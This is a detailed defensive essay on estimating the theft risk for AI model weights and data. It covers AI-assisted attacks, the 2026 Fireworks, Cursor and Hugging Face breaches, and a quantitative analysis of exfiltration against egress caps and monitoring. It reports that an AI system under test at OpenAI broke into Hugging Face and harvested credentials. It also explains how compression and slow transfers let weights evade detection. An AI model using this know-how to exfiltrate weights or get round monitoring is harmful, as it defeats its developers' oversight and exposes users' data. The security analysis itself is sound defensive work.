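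AI-run attacks can still be clumsy. In the JadePuffer ransomware attack, an agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. But it may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it failed to encrypt the victim's data reversibly, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). These mistakes spoil an extortion scheme, but they would not have hindered a thief who only wanted to copy files.

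The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models. The agents work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they are noisy and so, for now, easy to detect. The NCSC had not seen these attacks exploit any new kinds of weakness, and said that good ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

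Similarly, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's researchers identified a framework that exploited flaws without human input, and that those flaws already had patches. So the clearest gains for weak attackers are in the attacks that already worked best for them, against companies that have neglected basic security.

Zero-days may be the exception. Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos, which it first offered only to selected users, had found thousands of serious flaws. A flaw is of little use to a thief without a working exploit, but researchers had already used older models to produce sophisticated exploits in hours.

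Whether AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones is still in dispute. Google warned in September 2026 that AI was giving attackers with few resources the reach of a nation-state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* also says that attacks now require less skill, but that skilled attackers still get more out of the same tools.

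Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of attack and found no consistent pattern. AI raised the risk in seven, through a varying mix of more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and language models playing the role of security specialists supplied most of the estimates. The risk models also predate the agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence against the newer findings on novices.

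### How to adjust the 2024 scores

To account for an attacker's use of AI, it is better to keep the attacker in the class that fits their people, time and budget, and to raise the scores only for vectors where the obstacle was technical skill or hours of work. Counting an amateur with an agent as OC3 would wrongly credit them with abilities that software does not supply. For example, bribery scores 1 for an amateur and 4 for OC3, but a coding agent gives the amateur neither the money for a bribe nor an acquaintance inside the company.

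A change of one band is a sensible starting point, because the evidence establishes the direction of the change much better than its size, and tests without active defenders probably exaggerate the size. With a one-band change, the scores for the two weakest classes might change as follows.

| Attack vector | OC1: 2024 → adjusted | OC2: 2024 → adjusted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known flaw that the company has not patched** | 3 → 4 | 4 → 5 | Agents write and run the attack code |
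| **Exposed credentials** | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 | Agents search everywhere and don't get bored |
| **Expanding access after a break-in** | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 | Less skilled attackers now use AI inside networks |
| **Finding individual zero-days** | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | Public models find flaws in open-source code |
| **Flaws in AI software** | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | Much of this software is open source too |
| **Bribes and cooperation** | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | Needs money and contacts |
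| **Direct physical access** | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | Somebody has to be there |

The changes from 1 to 2 may matter most in practice. RAND treats anything above 1 as feasible, so a company that only wants to keep out amateurs would now have to plan for zero-days and flaws in its AI software.

There is less reason to change the scores for OC4 and OC5. State operations already score 4 or 5 on all the technical vectors in this table, so their scores have little room to rise. If AI helps states, much of the effect may be to let the same staff run more operations, which belongs in the estimate of the number of attempts.

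The estimated number of attempts by weak attackers also needs a separate adjustment. When a set of attacks costs less than $20 to run, an attacker can try many more companies, including ones that were never worth a person's time. The same probably applies to social engineering. RAND expected language models to automate deceptive emails tailored to one person, which would let attackers send more of them even if each is no more convincing than before.

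The assessor should write down the original score, the adjusted score, the reason and the date. Almost none of the participants could solve the harder challenges with the models of August 2025, but an agent using the models of April 2026 could solve them in about an hour, so an adjustment could be out of date within months. A company can also replace some of the guesswork by running an agent against a copy of its own system.

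Suppose that agents raise the chance of stealing a Brackwater contractor's login from 30% to 45%, and the chance of finding the key and using it from 50% to 80%, while the chance of copying out the weights stays at one in three. An operation's chance of success then rises from 5% to 12%. If the number of attempts doubles to 40 and they are independent, a successful theft within the year is more than 99% likely. Now suppose Brackwater deletes the key from its logs and replaces it with a new one, which leaves the thief a 2% chance of finding another way into the model store. Against the same attackers with the same tools, each operation's chance of success drops to 0.3%, and the chance of a successful theft within the year drops to 11%.

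## Checking the estimate against recorded incidents

RAND's scores are judgements about what attackers could do, and Brackwater's 11% also depends on guesses about one company. An assessor can check both against past incidents by recording what the attackers took in each one, how they got in and how the victim found out, then comparing these details with the estimate.

An incident is most useful when it conflicts with the estimate. If attackers got in by a route that the assessor never considered, the estimate needs to include it. If they did something the experts thought nearly impossible for that class of attacker, the score was probably too low. Incidents are a poor guide to how often a route works, because victims seldom publish the number of attempts that failed. One known success is consistent with a success rate of 70%, or with a rate of 1% over a hundred attempts.

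The experts knew of the famous cases, and RAND discarded opinions that conflicted with recorded attacks, so the scores already reflect much of what was public when the study came out in 2024. Only later incidents can provide an independent check.

### Two leaked models and no confirmed theft

Meta began giving its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model.

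The Mistral copy came from a customer, and the LLaMA copy presumably came from someone Meta had approved, so nobody had to break into either company. Neither leak therefore contradicts the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. That finding would still be correct if a developer had discovered a theft and not disclosed it, or had never discovered it.

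Both leaks happened after a developer had given copies to outsiders, so an assessor should treat every partner with a copy as a possible source. Both also became known only because the leaker published the files. If Mistral's customer had sold its copy to a single buyer, Mistral might never have known. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden marker that can show which customer a file came from, but a watermark helps only if the developer can examine the stolen copy.

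### The two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, much as Brackwater's host does. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. David recounts from the company's bulletins that the intruder had read the settings of customers' model evaluation jobs, where customers had stored keys and tokens for other services. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests customers send to models and the answers they get back).

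The second breach came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Attackers hit the provider on 23 October. The next day an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and ran a program that exposed more customer data, according to the Fireworks statement that Greig quotes. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Fireworks detected this break-in the same day. As of its November bulletin, the company had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

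Fireworks published that bulletin on 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42, and it described much wider damage. Intruders had reached customers' account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks still had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked, and 杨 notes that the company's inference service does not keep them by default.

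According to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal, the intruders accessed datasets and incomplete models in the first breach. The reassuring first bulletin and the alarming second one therefore partly describe the same intrusion. The first bulletin came out on 9 October, three days after the discovery, when "no evidence" meant only that investigators had not found any yet, so it was not necessarily careless.

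The access to weights matters because it is closer to a publicly confirmed theft of weights than either of the earlier leaks. How serious it was depends partly on what "incomplete" means. A checkpoint from late in a training run may work almost as well as the finished model, but a model missing half its files will not normally run. 杨 uses a Chinese word that means "unfinished", which suggests checkpoints, but the English reports have only "incomplete". It is also unclear whether the intruders copied the weights out. David writes that they reached the weights, while a subheading in 杨's report describes the weights as leaked. The assessor should therefore record confirmed access to incomplete weights and leave exfiltration as unknown.

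### What happened to Uber, Cursor and Notion

On 7 October, the day after Fireworks found the misuse, an intruder used stolen credentials to open a cloud storage account that Uber had set up for a service provider. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) identifies the provider as Fireworks. The intruder got images of driver's licences, as well as names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The breach affected 149,346 people in the United States (CyberSec24, *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records*, 2026). Uber's security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid, and Uber learned of the breach only when the provider told it on 9 October.

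Uber's files were in a storage account that Uber had created, which may explain why the first Fireworks bulletin did not mention stolen datasets. A supplier that searches only its own systems for missing files can easily overlook files that its keys open in a customer's account.

The attack on Cursor, the coding company, followed the kind of chain that the inventory is meant to reveal. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* sets out the steps:

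1. An attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, and used it to copy data from a storage area that the two companies shared.
2. The data consisted of records of coding agents at work, mostly from 2025. A small number contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. With those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff use. The tools held archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials, which users had sent to the support team.
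4. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to place tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store from which Cursor's users download add-ons. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

The key in the first step could only read files, so it might have looked fairly harmless. Cursor says the exposed records came from fewer than 0.05% of its users who had not turned on its privacy mode, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials in them. Those credentials were enough for the attacker to continue the attack, so an assessor who rated the shared storage by the number of customers in it would have badly underestimated the danger. Cursor says its own monitoring identified the unauthorised activity. Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked the attempt.

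Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify how customers were using its AI features. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion investigated and concluded that this was synthetic test data and involved no customers. It disconnected from Fireworks the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data after all. On 8 November Notion received the final dataset from Fireworks and found transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion's assistant.

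The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most had no label showing who wrote them. Notion still advised affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a conversation. Unlabelled transcripts can still contain details that identify the writer, and a thief can use a key without knowing whose it is.

### Separating confirmed facts from inference

The companies have confirmed that intruders misused Fireworks' internal credentials, that a second intrusion came through a cloud provider, and that Uber, Cursor and Notion each lost data through a supplier. The links between these incidents are partly inference. David points out that none of the public statements confirm that the events were one break-in with three further victims.

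The Uber intrusion fits the first breach well, because it came one day after Fireworks found the misuse. Cursor does not say when its records were copied, so its key may have leaked in either breach. Notion heard from Fireworks nine days after the second breach, so that breach is the more likely source, but the message could also have followed a slow investigation of the first.

The identity of the attackers is also uncertain. Fireworks linked the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group that sells stolen access to language models but, according to Claims Journal, did not say who was behind the second. Greig quotes Fireworks referring to "the unauthorized third party", which may mean that the same people came back, but this is weak evidence. By mid-November Fireworks had not said how anyone obtained its internal credentials. The assessor can enter "valid credentials" as the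 route but has to leave blank how the attackers got them.

These gaps affect the count. An assessor estimating how often hosting companies are breached should count Fireworks once or twice, not five times. Estimating how likely a customer is to be harmed requires the number of customers affected, which Fireworks has described only as limited. The three named companies are the minimum for that number.

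If the group wanted access it could resell, it was probably looking for keys and may have found the datasets and weights by accident. An asset can be at risk even if nobody set out to steal it, so the number of attempts in an estimate should include attacks aimed at anything stored nearby.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that the company detected on its own systems in July 2026. The intruder got in with a malicious dataset. When Hugging Face's software processed the dataset, two weaknesses let the intruder's code run on one of the company's machines. The intruder then took fuller control of the machine, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines that work together) over a weekend.

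In this first notice, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had not yet worked out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. According to a fuller reconstruction on 27 July, summarised in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the intruder had also reached an internal database, a small set of source code repositories and five customer datasets, and had gained permission to change files. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to use its stores of credentials and keys, but the intruder opened one stored item that contained 136 keys.

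Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered the public models or any software the company ships to users, and it found no bulk copying from the database. These findings cover only the logs and machines it examined, so they do not rule out that data left the network.

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out security alerts that a person should review, and it detected the intrusion from several alerts that the model had linked. The intruder was active in the company's systems for about two and a half days before Hugging Face cut off access. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

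The investigators then had a log of more than 17,000 actions to read. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. AI agents worked out the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

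On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was an AI system it had been testing internally.

### Sorting the incidents

On 4 May 2026, Braintrust, a start-up whose software monitors AI applications, discovered suspicious activity in one of its cloud accounts. Paganini (2026) reports in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* that the incident may have exposed the keys customers use to reach AI models.

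| Incident | What outsiders obtained or reached | How they got in | How the victim found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta, 2023** | Complete LLaMA weights | Probably through an approved recipient | Someone published the files |
| **Mistral, 2024** | Compressed weights of an older model | Through a customer's employee | Someone published the files |
| **Braintrust, May 2026** | Possibly customers' keys to AI models | Through a cloud account | Noticed suspicious activity |
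| **Hugging Face, July 2026** | Internal data, credentials, source code, five customer datasets | Malicious dataset that ran code | AI-assisted monitoring |
| **Fireworks, 6 October 2026** | Secrets, billing data, datasets, incomplete weights | Internal credentials | Discovered the misuse; method not public |
| **Fireworks, 24 October 2026** | More customer data | Through a cloud provider | Detected it the same day |
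| **Uber, October 2026** | Licence data of 149,346 people | A provider's valid credentials | The provider told it |
| **Cursor, October 2026** | Agent records, secrets, archived source code | Key issued to Fireworks, then secrets in the records | Its own monitoring |
| **Notion, autumn 2026** | Customers' conversations with its assistant | Through Fireworks | Fireworks told it |

The 2026 cases are consistent with RAND's score for exposed credentials. Its experts gave them a 4 for organised criminals, and intruders used valid credentials at Fireworks, Uber and Cursor. These cases give no reason to lower the score, but we would need a count of failed attempts to show that it should be 4 rather than 3 or 5.

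Suppliers deserve more attention than a reader of the 2024 study might give them. The study's panel disagreed about supply chain attacks, but since then intruders have reached Fireworks through its cloud provider, and three of its customers have lost data through a supplier. Even if all three losses came from one intrusion, an assessor whose estimate for this kind of attack covers a wide range has reason to move towards the upper end.

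The Hugging Face case supports the higher scores suggested earlier for flaws in AI software, since the intruder got in through code that processes datasets. It is decent evidence that such flaws exist and that an AI agent can exploit them. But few attackers have access to a system like the one OpenAI was testing, so the case is weak evidence about what an amateur could do with a cheap model.

Four of the eight victims (Meta, Mistral, Uber and Notion) learned of their loss from a supplier or from whoever published the files. A company that assumes it would notice a theft should explain what would alert it, particularly if the thief logs in with a valid key.

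Each entry in the assessor's table should include the date of the notice behind it, because companies can revise their accounts of an incident. Fireworks widened its early conclusion about the damage after about a month, Notion after six days and Hugging Face after eleven days, so a first notice is best read as a minimum. Later corrections can also narrow a claim, as when Hugging Face, at the end of July, toned down its description of what the five customer datasets contained.

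### Using the record to correct an estimate

The estimate that Brackwater has an 11% chance of losing its weights within a year covers thefts that start with a contractor's login. It leaves out a break-in at the hosting company, where a thief could take the weights without using Brackwater's accounts. The Fireworks incident is a clear example of this route.

Suppose the assessor guesses that the host has a 20% chance of a serious breach in a year. If such a breach exposes the weights of one customer in 20, the new route adds a 1% chance of loss. If the two routes are independent, the total chance of loss is 1 − (0.89 × 0.99), or about 12%. If the breach exposes half the customers' weights, the new route adds 10% and the total rises to about 20%. The difference depends on how well the host separates its customers, so Brackwater should ask its host about that first.

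The same route probably poses a greater risk to Brackwater's access keys. The intruders at Fireworks reached customers' secrets in the first breach, and a set of keys is small enough to copy instantly. The assessor should therefore correct the estimate for each asset separately.

### Limits of incident records

Incident records contain only thefts that someone noticed and made public, and some kinds of theft are more likely than others to be noticed and disclosed. A thief who resells access to language models runs up a bill that the victim will eventually see, and one who tampers with software leaves altered files behind. Someone who copies weights and runs them quietly on their own machines leaves neither a bill nor altered files. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became famous because the leakers released the files to everyone, whereas a spy would keep them secret.

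Companies also have stronger reasons to report some losses than others. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general, as US law generally requires when a breach exposes details such as driver's licence numbers. A developer that lost weights but no personal data might have no similar duty to tell the public, and many commercial reasons not to. Governments may also want to keep a case secret during an investigation.

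Investigators' evidence can be incomplete even when a company is open about a breach. Hugging Face could count the intruder's actions because it recovered a log of them. A more careful intruder might have deleted the log or worked only on machines without one. Hugging Face was also unusually lucky to learn who the intruder was, because OpenAI came forward, which a foreign intelligence agency would not have done.

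There are also very few cases, and they are not typical. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that a single unusual test cannot show how often AI agents will break into other companies. The nine rows in the table are not independent observations, since five involve Fireworks. Removing one supplier from the list would considerably change how important supply chains appear.

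Even a complete list of thefts would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many systems were at risk. Two breaches in a year would mean a 10% yearly chance per company if there were 20 comparable hosting companies, and 1% if there were 200. The assessor has to decide which companies are comparable and find out how many exist. Giving the rate for both a low and a high count is usually more honest than picking one.

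The same problem makes it hard to learn much from the absence of confirmed weight thefts up to December 2025. Suppose there were ten frontier developers over three years, which makes 30 developer-years. Let p be the chance that a developer loses its weights to a thief in a given year, and d the chance that such a theft becomes public. If the years are independent, the chance of seeing no public theft at all is:

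(1 − p × d)^30

| Yearly chance of theft (p) | Every theft becomes public (d = 1) | Half do (d = 0.5) | One in ten does (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 55% | 74% | 94% |
| **10%** | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| **20%** | 0.1% | 4% | 55% |

If every theft became public, an empty record would be strong evidence against a yearly risk of 20%, because at that risk the record would be empty only about once in 800 times. If only one theft in ten became public, the record would be empty more than half the time at a risk of 20% and 94% of the time at a risk of 2%. The second probability is less than twice the first, so an empty record would barely help the assessor choose between the two risks.

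The right value of d depends on the attacker. Criminals who resell what they steal or extort money from victims tend to make themselves known, so d for them may be fairly high. For states it is probably low, since RAND's national security experts knew of many attacks that had never become public. Brackwater, whose main threat is criminals, can revise its estimate substantially in either direction based on the record. A frontier developer that worries about states should raise its estimate when it learns of a successful attack on a similar company, but should lower it only very slightly if no such attack has come to light.

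## Estimating whether weights could leave the network unnoticed

Brackwater's estimate still relies on a guess that a thief who has opened the model store has a one-in-three chance of copying out 140 GB before anyone intervenes. The size of the weights makes a better estimate possible. A large model can take days or months to move if the thief has to avoid attention, and every extra day gives the defender another chance to spot the transfer, whereas a password can leave the network in an instant.

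In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that an egress limit, a cap on the data leaving a developer's servers, might make weights much easier to secure than most files. If the cap were tight enough, even an attacker who fully controlled those servers couldn't get the weights out over the network. Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits in May 2025 and said it expected them eventually to be low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult.

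### How the calculation works

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) set out a simple model of weight theft. The attacker has already broken into a server that runs the LLM, and can read the weights. They send the weights to accounts they control, mixed in with the server's ordinary answers, and do so slowly to avoid attention. Each day the defender has the same chance, p, of noticing. If the defender notices before the copy is complete, the theft fails.

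The time T, in days, is the amount of data to move divided by the amount that can leave unnoticed each day. The thief has to escape notice on every one of those days, so:

chance of success = (1 − p)^T

In the paper, the amount to move is M × c, where M is the size of the model and c is the "compression ratio". Because the formula multiplies by c, c must be the fraction left after compression, which is 1/16 for a sixteenfold reduction. Entering 16 instead would wrongly imply that compressing a model makes it slower to steal.

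Brown and colleagues apply this to a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3,600 GB, on a service with 100 million daily users. At their upper limits for what the attacker can use, the attacker could move 0.6 GB of stolen data a day out of a text-only service. The full model would take about 6,000 days to move, and a copy shrunk to 1/32 of its size would take 188. If the daily chance of detection, p, is 0.1%, shrinking the model raises the chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%.

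The type of output affects how long the theft takes about as much as compression does. If the service also sends each user one image a day, the full model would take 118 days to leave the network and the compressed copy less than four. With half an hour each of voice and video per user, the full model could leave in under four hours. A company that adds images or video to a text service should redo its estimate.

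### An example with round numbers

The figures below are invented for illustration. A model takes up 1,000 GB, and at first 10 GB a day can leave the network unnoticed.

| Data to move | Unnoticed flow per day | Daily chance of detection (p) | Time needed (T) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 GB** | 10 GB | 1% | 100 days | 37% |
| **62.5 GB** (shrunk sixteenfold) | 10 GB | 1% | 6.25 days | 94% |
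| **62.5 GB** | 1 GB | 1% | 62.5 days | 53% |
| **62.5 GB** | 10 GB | 10% | 6.25 days | 52% |
| **62.5 GB** | 1 GB | 10% | 62.5 days | about 0.1% |

With compression, the thief goes from probably failing to almost certainly succeeding. Capping the flow at 1 GB a day brings the chance of success back down to 53%, and improving detection so that p is ten times as high brings it down to almost the same level. The two controls have similar effects because, when p is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on p × T, and cutting the flow to a tenth multiplies T by ten.

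The two measures work much better together, multiplying p × T by 100 and cutting the thief's chance of going unnoticed to about one in 700. A company that can afford only one measure can choose the cheaper, but neither is enough here alone.

### How much a thief can shrink the weights

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by no more than a factor of four, because the compressed model must still work well at full speed. A thief can compress further, since a damaged copy can be repaired later with more training. Under this looser requirement, Brown and colleagues shrank Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight. They call this sixteenfold compression, although it is closer to fourteenfold when measured from the usual 16 bits.

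After the repair, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. It also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, so the test score probably understates the damage.

Qwen2-7B, with 7 billion weights, lost much more. At 1.5 bits per weight its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, and even at 3 bits it reached only 65.5%. It received a twentieth of the repair training that the smaller model got, so this doesn't show that larger models are harder to shrink. Still, the result that would help thieves comes from one model, far smaller than anything a state would be likely to steal.

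The paper suggests that larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps 160-fold for Llama-3-70B. But for that model, the researchers measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, because they lacked the computing resources to fully test whether the model still worked. I would treat compression much beyond sixteenfold as a hypothesis.

The sixteenfold figure also overstates how much some current models can be shrunk, because their weights are already stored at fewer bits. The open model *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion weights, but its developer released them at about 4 bits each, so they take up roughly 1,400 GB instead of the 5,600 GB they would need at 16 bits. Shrinking them to 1 bit each would be only a fourfold reduction. An assessor should multiply the number of weights by the bits per weight that a useful copy would need, rather than apply a ratio to the size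 of the file on the server.

If the 1,000 GB in the example were already stored at 4 bits per weight, a copy at 1 bit would be 250 GB. At 1 GB a day and a p of 1%, the thief's chance of going unnoticed would be 8%, compared with 53% for the 62.5 GB copy. The assessor should calculate both, because nobody has published a test on a frontier model that shows which estimate is more accurate.

### Choosing the daily chance of detection

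Brown and colleagues describe their value for p as highly situational, and the example's 1% is invented. Records of real intrusions provide a rough check. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident investigators, gives the dwell time of intruders in 2025, or how long they were in a network before anyone discovered them. If the daily chance of detection, p, were constant, a median dwell time of m days would imply that p is 1 − 0.5^(1/m), because half of all intrusions last longer than the median.

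| Intrusions | Dwell time | Implied p | Chance of moving 62.5 GB at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All cases** | Median 14 days | 4.8% | 5% |
| **Espionage** | Median 122 days | 0.6% | 70% |
| **Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor** | Average 393 days | 0.3% | 85% |

The same cap would stop almost every ordinary intruder but let most spies through, so an assessor needs a separate p for each class of attacker, as RAND's scores also differ by class.

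These values of p are probably too high, because Mandiant's figures, like other incident records, leave out intrusions that nobody discovered. In 14% of the recorded cases the attackers told the victim, usually to demand money, and in another 34% an outside organisation did. Only 52% of victims first found the evidence internally, so a company relying on its own monitoring should expect to take longer than the overall median to detect an intrusion.

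They could also be too low, because most of these intruders were not moving hundreds of gigabytes, and a large transfer gives monitoring tools more to detect than a quiet intruder does. The company can measure this itself by having its security team move a harmless file as large as the weights and recording how long it takes anyone to react.

### If the daily chance changes

The formula assumes that the chance of detection, p, is the same each day and independent of previous days. In practice, p depends partly on how fast the thief moves data, which Brown and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. If p is fixed, a thief should always move data as fast as possible. But if p rises in proportion to the flow, p × T stays the same at any speed, and the thief gains almost nothing by going faster.

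Monitoring may also add up small signs of theft over time. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested such a method, which caught the faster leaks on some models but missed some of the slowest. Against this kind of monitoring, p starts low and rises as the theft continues, so a thief with a large file is worse off than the formula implies.

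The chances of catching the thief on different days may not be independent, which would be worse for the defender. If the monitoring can't detect the thief's method on Monday, it probably can't on Tuesday either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company's tools can't detect the method at all, and otherwise they have a 2% chance of catching the thief each day. The average is still 1% a day, but over 100 days the thief's chance of success is 57%, rather than the 37% given by the formula for independent days. Over 1,000 days, the formula gives the thief almost no chance, while the true figure is still 50%. Slowing a thief down therefore helps much less if the tools can't detect the method.

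The model assumes that the defender stops the transfer as soon as they notice it, but at Hugging Face the intruder stayed active for about two and a half days, over a weekend. A delay that long hardly matters if the transfer takes 62.5 days, but it matters a great deal if the whole copy can leave in six.

### What a hard cap can do without detection

An egress limit still delays a thief whom nobody notices. The draft standard for RAND's highest level of security, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), relies on a cap enforced in hardware that holds "even if attempts go undetected". The cap is meant to make T longer than the time the weights remain valuable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* similarly notes that if a leak takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

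Suppose a stolen model would be worthless after two years. To keep a 62.5 GB copy inside the network for that long without detection controls, all outgoing data must be capped at about 86 MB a day. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user generates ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes, so 86 MB is enough for fewer than 3,000 users.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and say that a developer needs other controls if it isn't. A model that a developer uses only for its own research may well meet this condition, but a popular chatbot is unlikely to. On Brown and colleagues' figures, 100 million users receive 3,000 GB of text in legitimate answers each day, which is almost the size of the 3,600 GB model.

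Redwood Research was more hopeful, partly because it expected the total text generated by a developer's best model to be not vastly larger than the model itself, and thought developers might compress that text as much as a hundredfold before it left the network. Even so, it gave only about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about 60% to the weaker claim that compressing and limiting uploads would be a useful line of defence. The post acknowledges that it was not written by a security specialist, but the 25% estimate still seems about right for public services.

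The cap also has to apply to the total flow from all servers. If an attacker controls 10,000 servers, a limit of 1 GB a day per server would allow 10,000 GB a day. Each server would need to leak only a ten-thousandth of the weights, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* warns that such a theft could finish before anyone has time to respond.

### Break-ins, insiders and partial copies

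The chance of success in this model applies only to an attacker who can already read the weights, so it replaces only the last factor in an estimate like Brackwater's.

The model also does not cover insiders who can carry a drive out of the building. For them, T is close to zero whatever the egress limit, so the assessor has to estimate the risk of physical theft separately.

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. This is reasonable for a file with whole sections missing, though their own results show that further training can repair a good deal of damage. The assumption changes the numbers only modestly. If four-fifths of the 62.5 GB were enough, a thief taking 1 GB a day would need 50 days instead of 62.5, and with a p of 1% the chance of success would rise from 53% to 61%.

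The assumption is plainly false for other assets. Brackwater's 3 million transcripts take up 18 GB, so a thief would need 18 days to copy them all under a cap of 1 GB a day. But the thief would have about 167,000 customer conversations by the end of the first day, and each is worth something without the rest.

### Correcting Brackwater's estimate

Brackwater's host has no egress limit on its model store. Copying the 140 GB of weights over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, and the thief doesn't need to shrink them first. Unless an alarm cuts off the transfer within minutes, the chance that the weights get out is close to 100%, so the estimate of one in three was far too low.

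The last step is now almost certain to succeed, so an operation's chance of success triples from 0.3% to 0.9%, even after Brackwater has removed the key from its logs. Over 40 independent attempts in a year, the chance of losing the weights through a contractor's login rises from 11% to 30%.

Suppose the host now limits the store to 1 GB a day, and that Mandiant's overall median applies to Brackwater's attackers. Copying the uncompressed weights would take 140 days, and the thief would have about a 0.1% chance of finishing. A thief who could compress them fourteenfold would need ten days and have a 61% chance. Few criminals would put that much work into stealing a customer-service model built on weights that anyone can download, so the chance for Brackwater is probably closer to 0.1%. The limit must also cover the backup and the forgotten checkpoint in the old test project.

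## Judging the harm that would follow

An assessor can't judge how serious a 30% chance of losing the weights within a year is without knowing what harm the loss would do. Gipiškis and colleagues define harm as damage or loss to people, property and the environment, so the assessor has to count victims outside the company. At Brackwater, most of those outside victims would be shoppers who wrote to an online shop and have never heard of Brackwater.

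The assessor also needs to know how fast the damage builds up and how much of it the owner can undo. The speeds below are rough judgements.

| Asset | Who is hurt | How fast | What the owner can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights of a closed frontier model** | Developer; the public, if the model is dangerous | Days to years | Nothing, since the copy keeps working |
| **Private fine-tuned model** | Owner; people whose data it memorised | Weeks to years | Nothing |
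| **Training data** | People and companies it describes; owner | Days to years | Nothing |
| **User transcripts** | Users and anyone they mention | Hours if they contain passwords, otherwise up to years | Users can replace passwords, but nobody can recall the text |
| **Secrets** | Owner, then everyone whose data they open | Minutes to hours | Owner can replace them, but not recover what the thief took with them |
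| **Source code** | Owner; customers, if the thief finds a flaw | Days to months | Owner can fix flaws and replace keys in the code |
| **Computing capacity** | Whoever pays the bill; victims of whatever the thief runs | Minutes to hours | Owner can cut off access and perhaps dispute the bill |

### Secrets, personal data and private models

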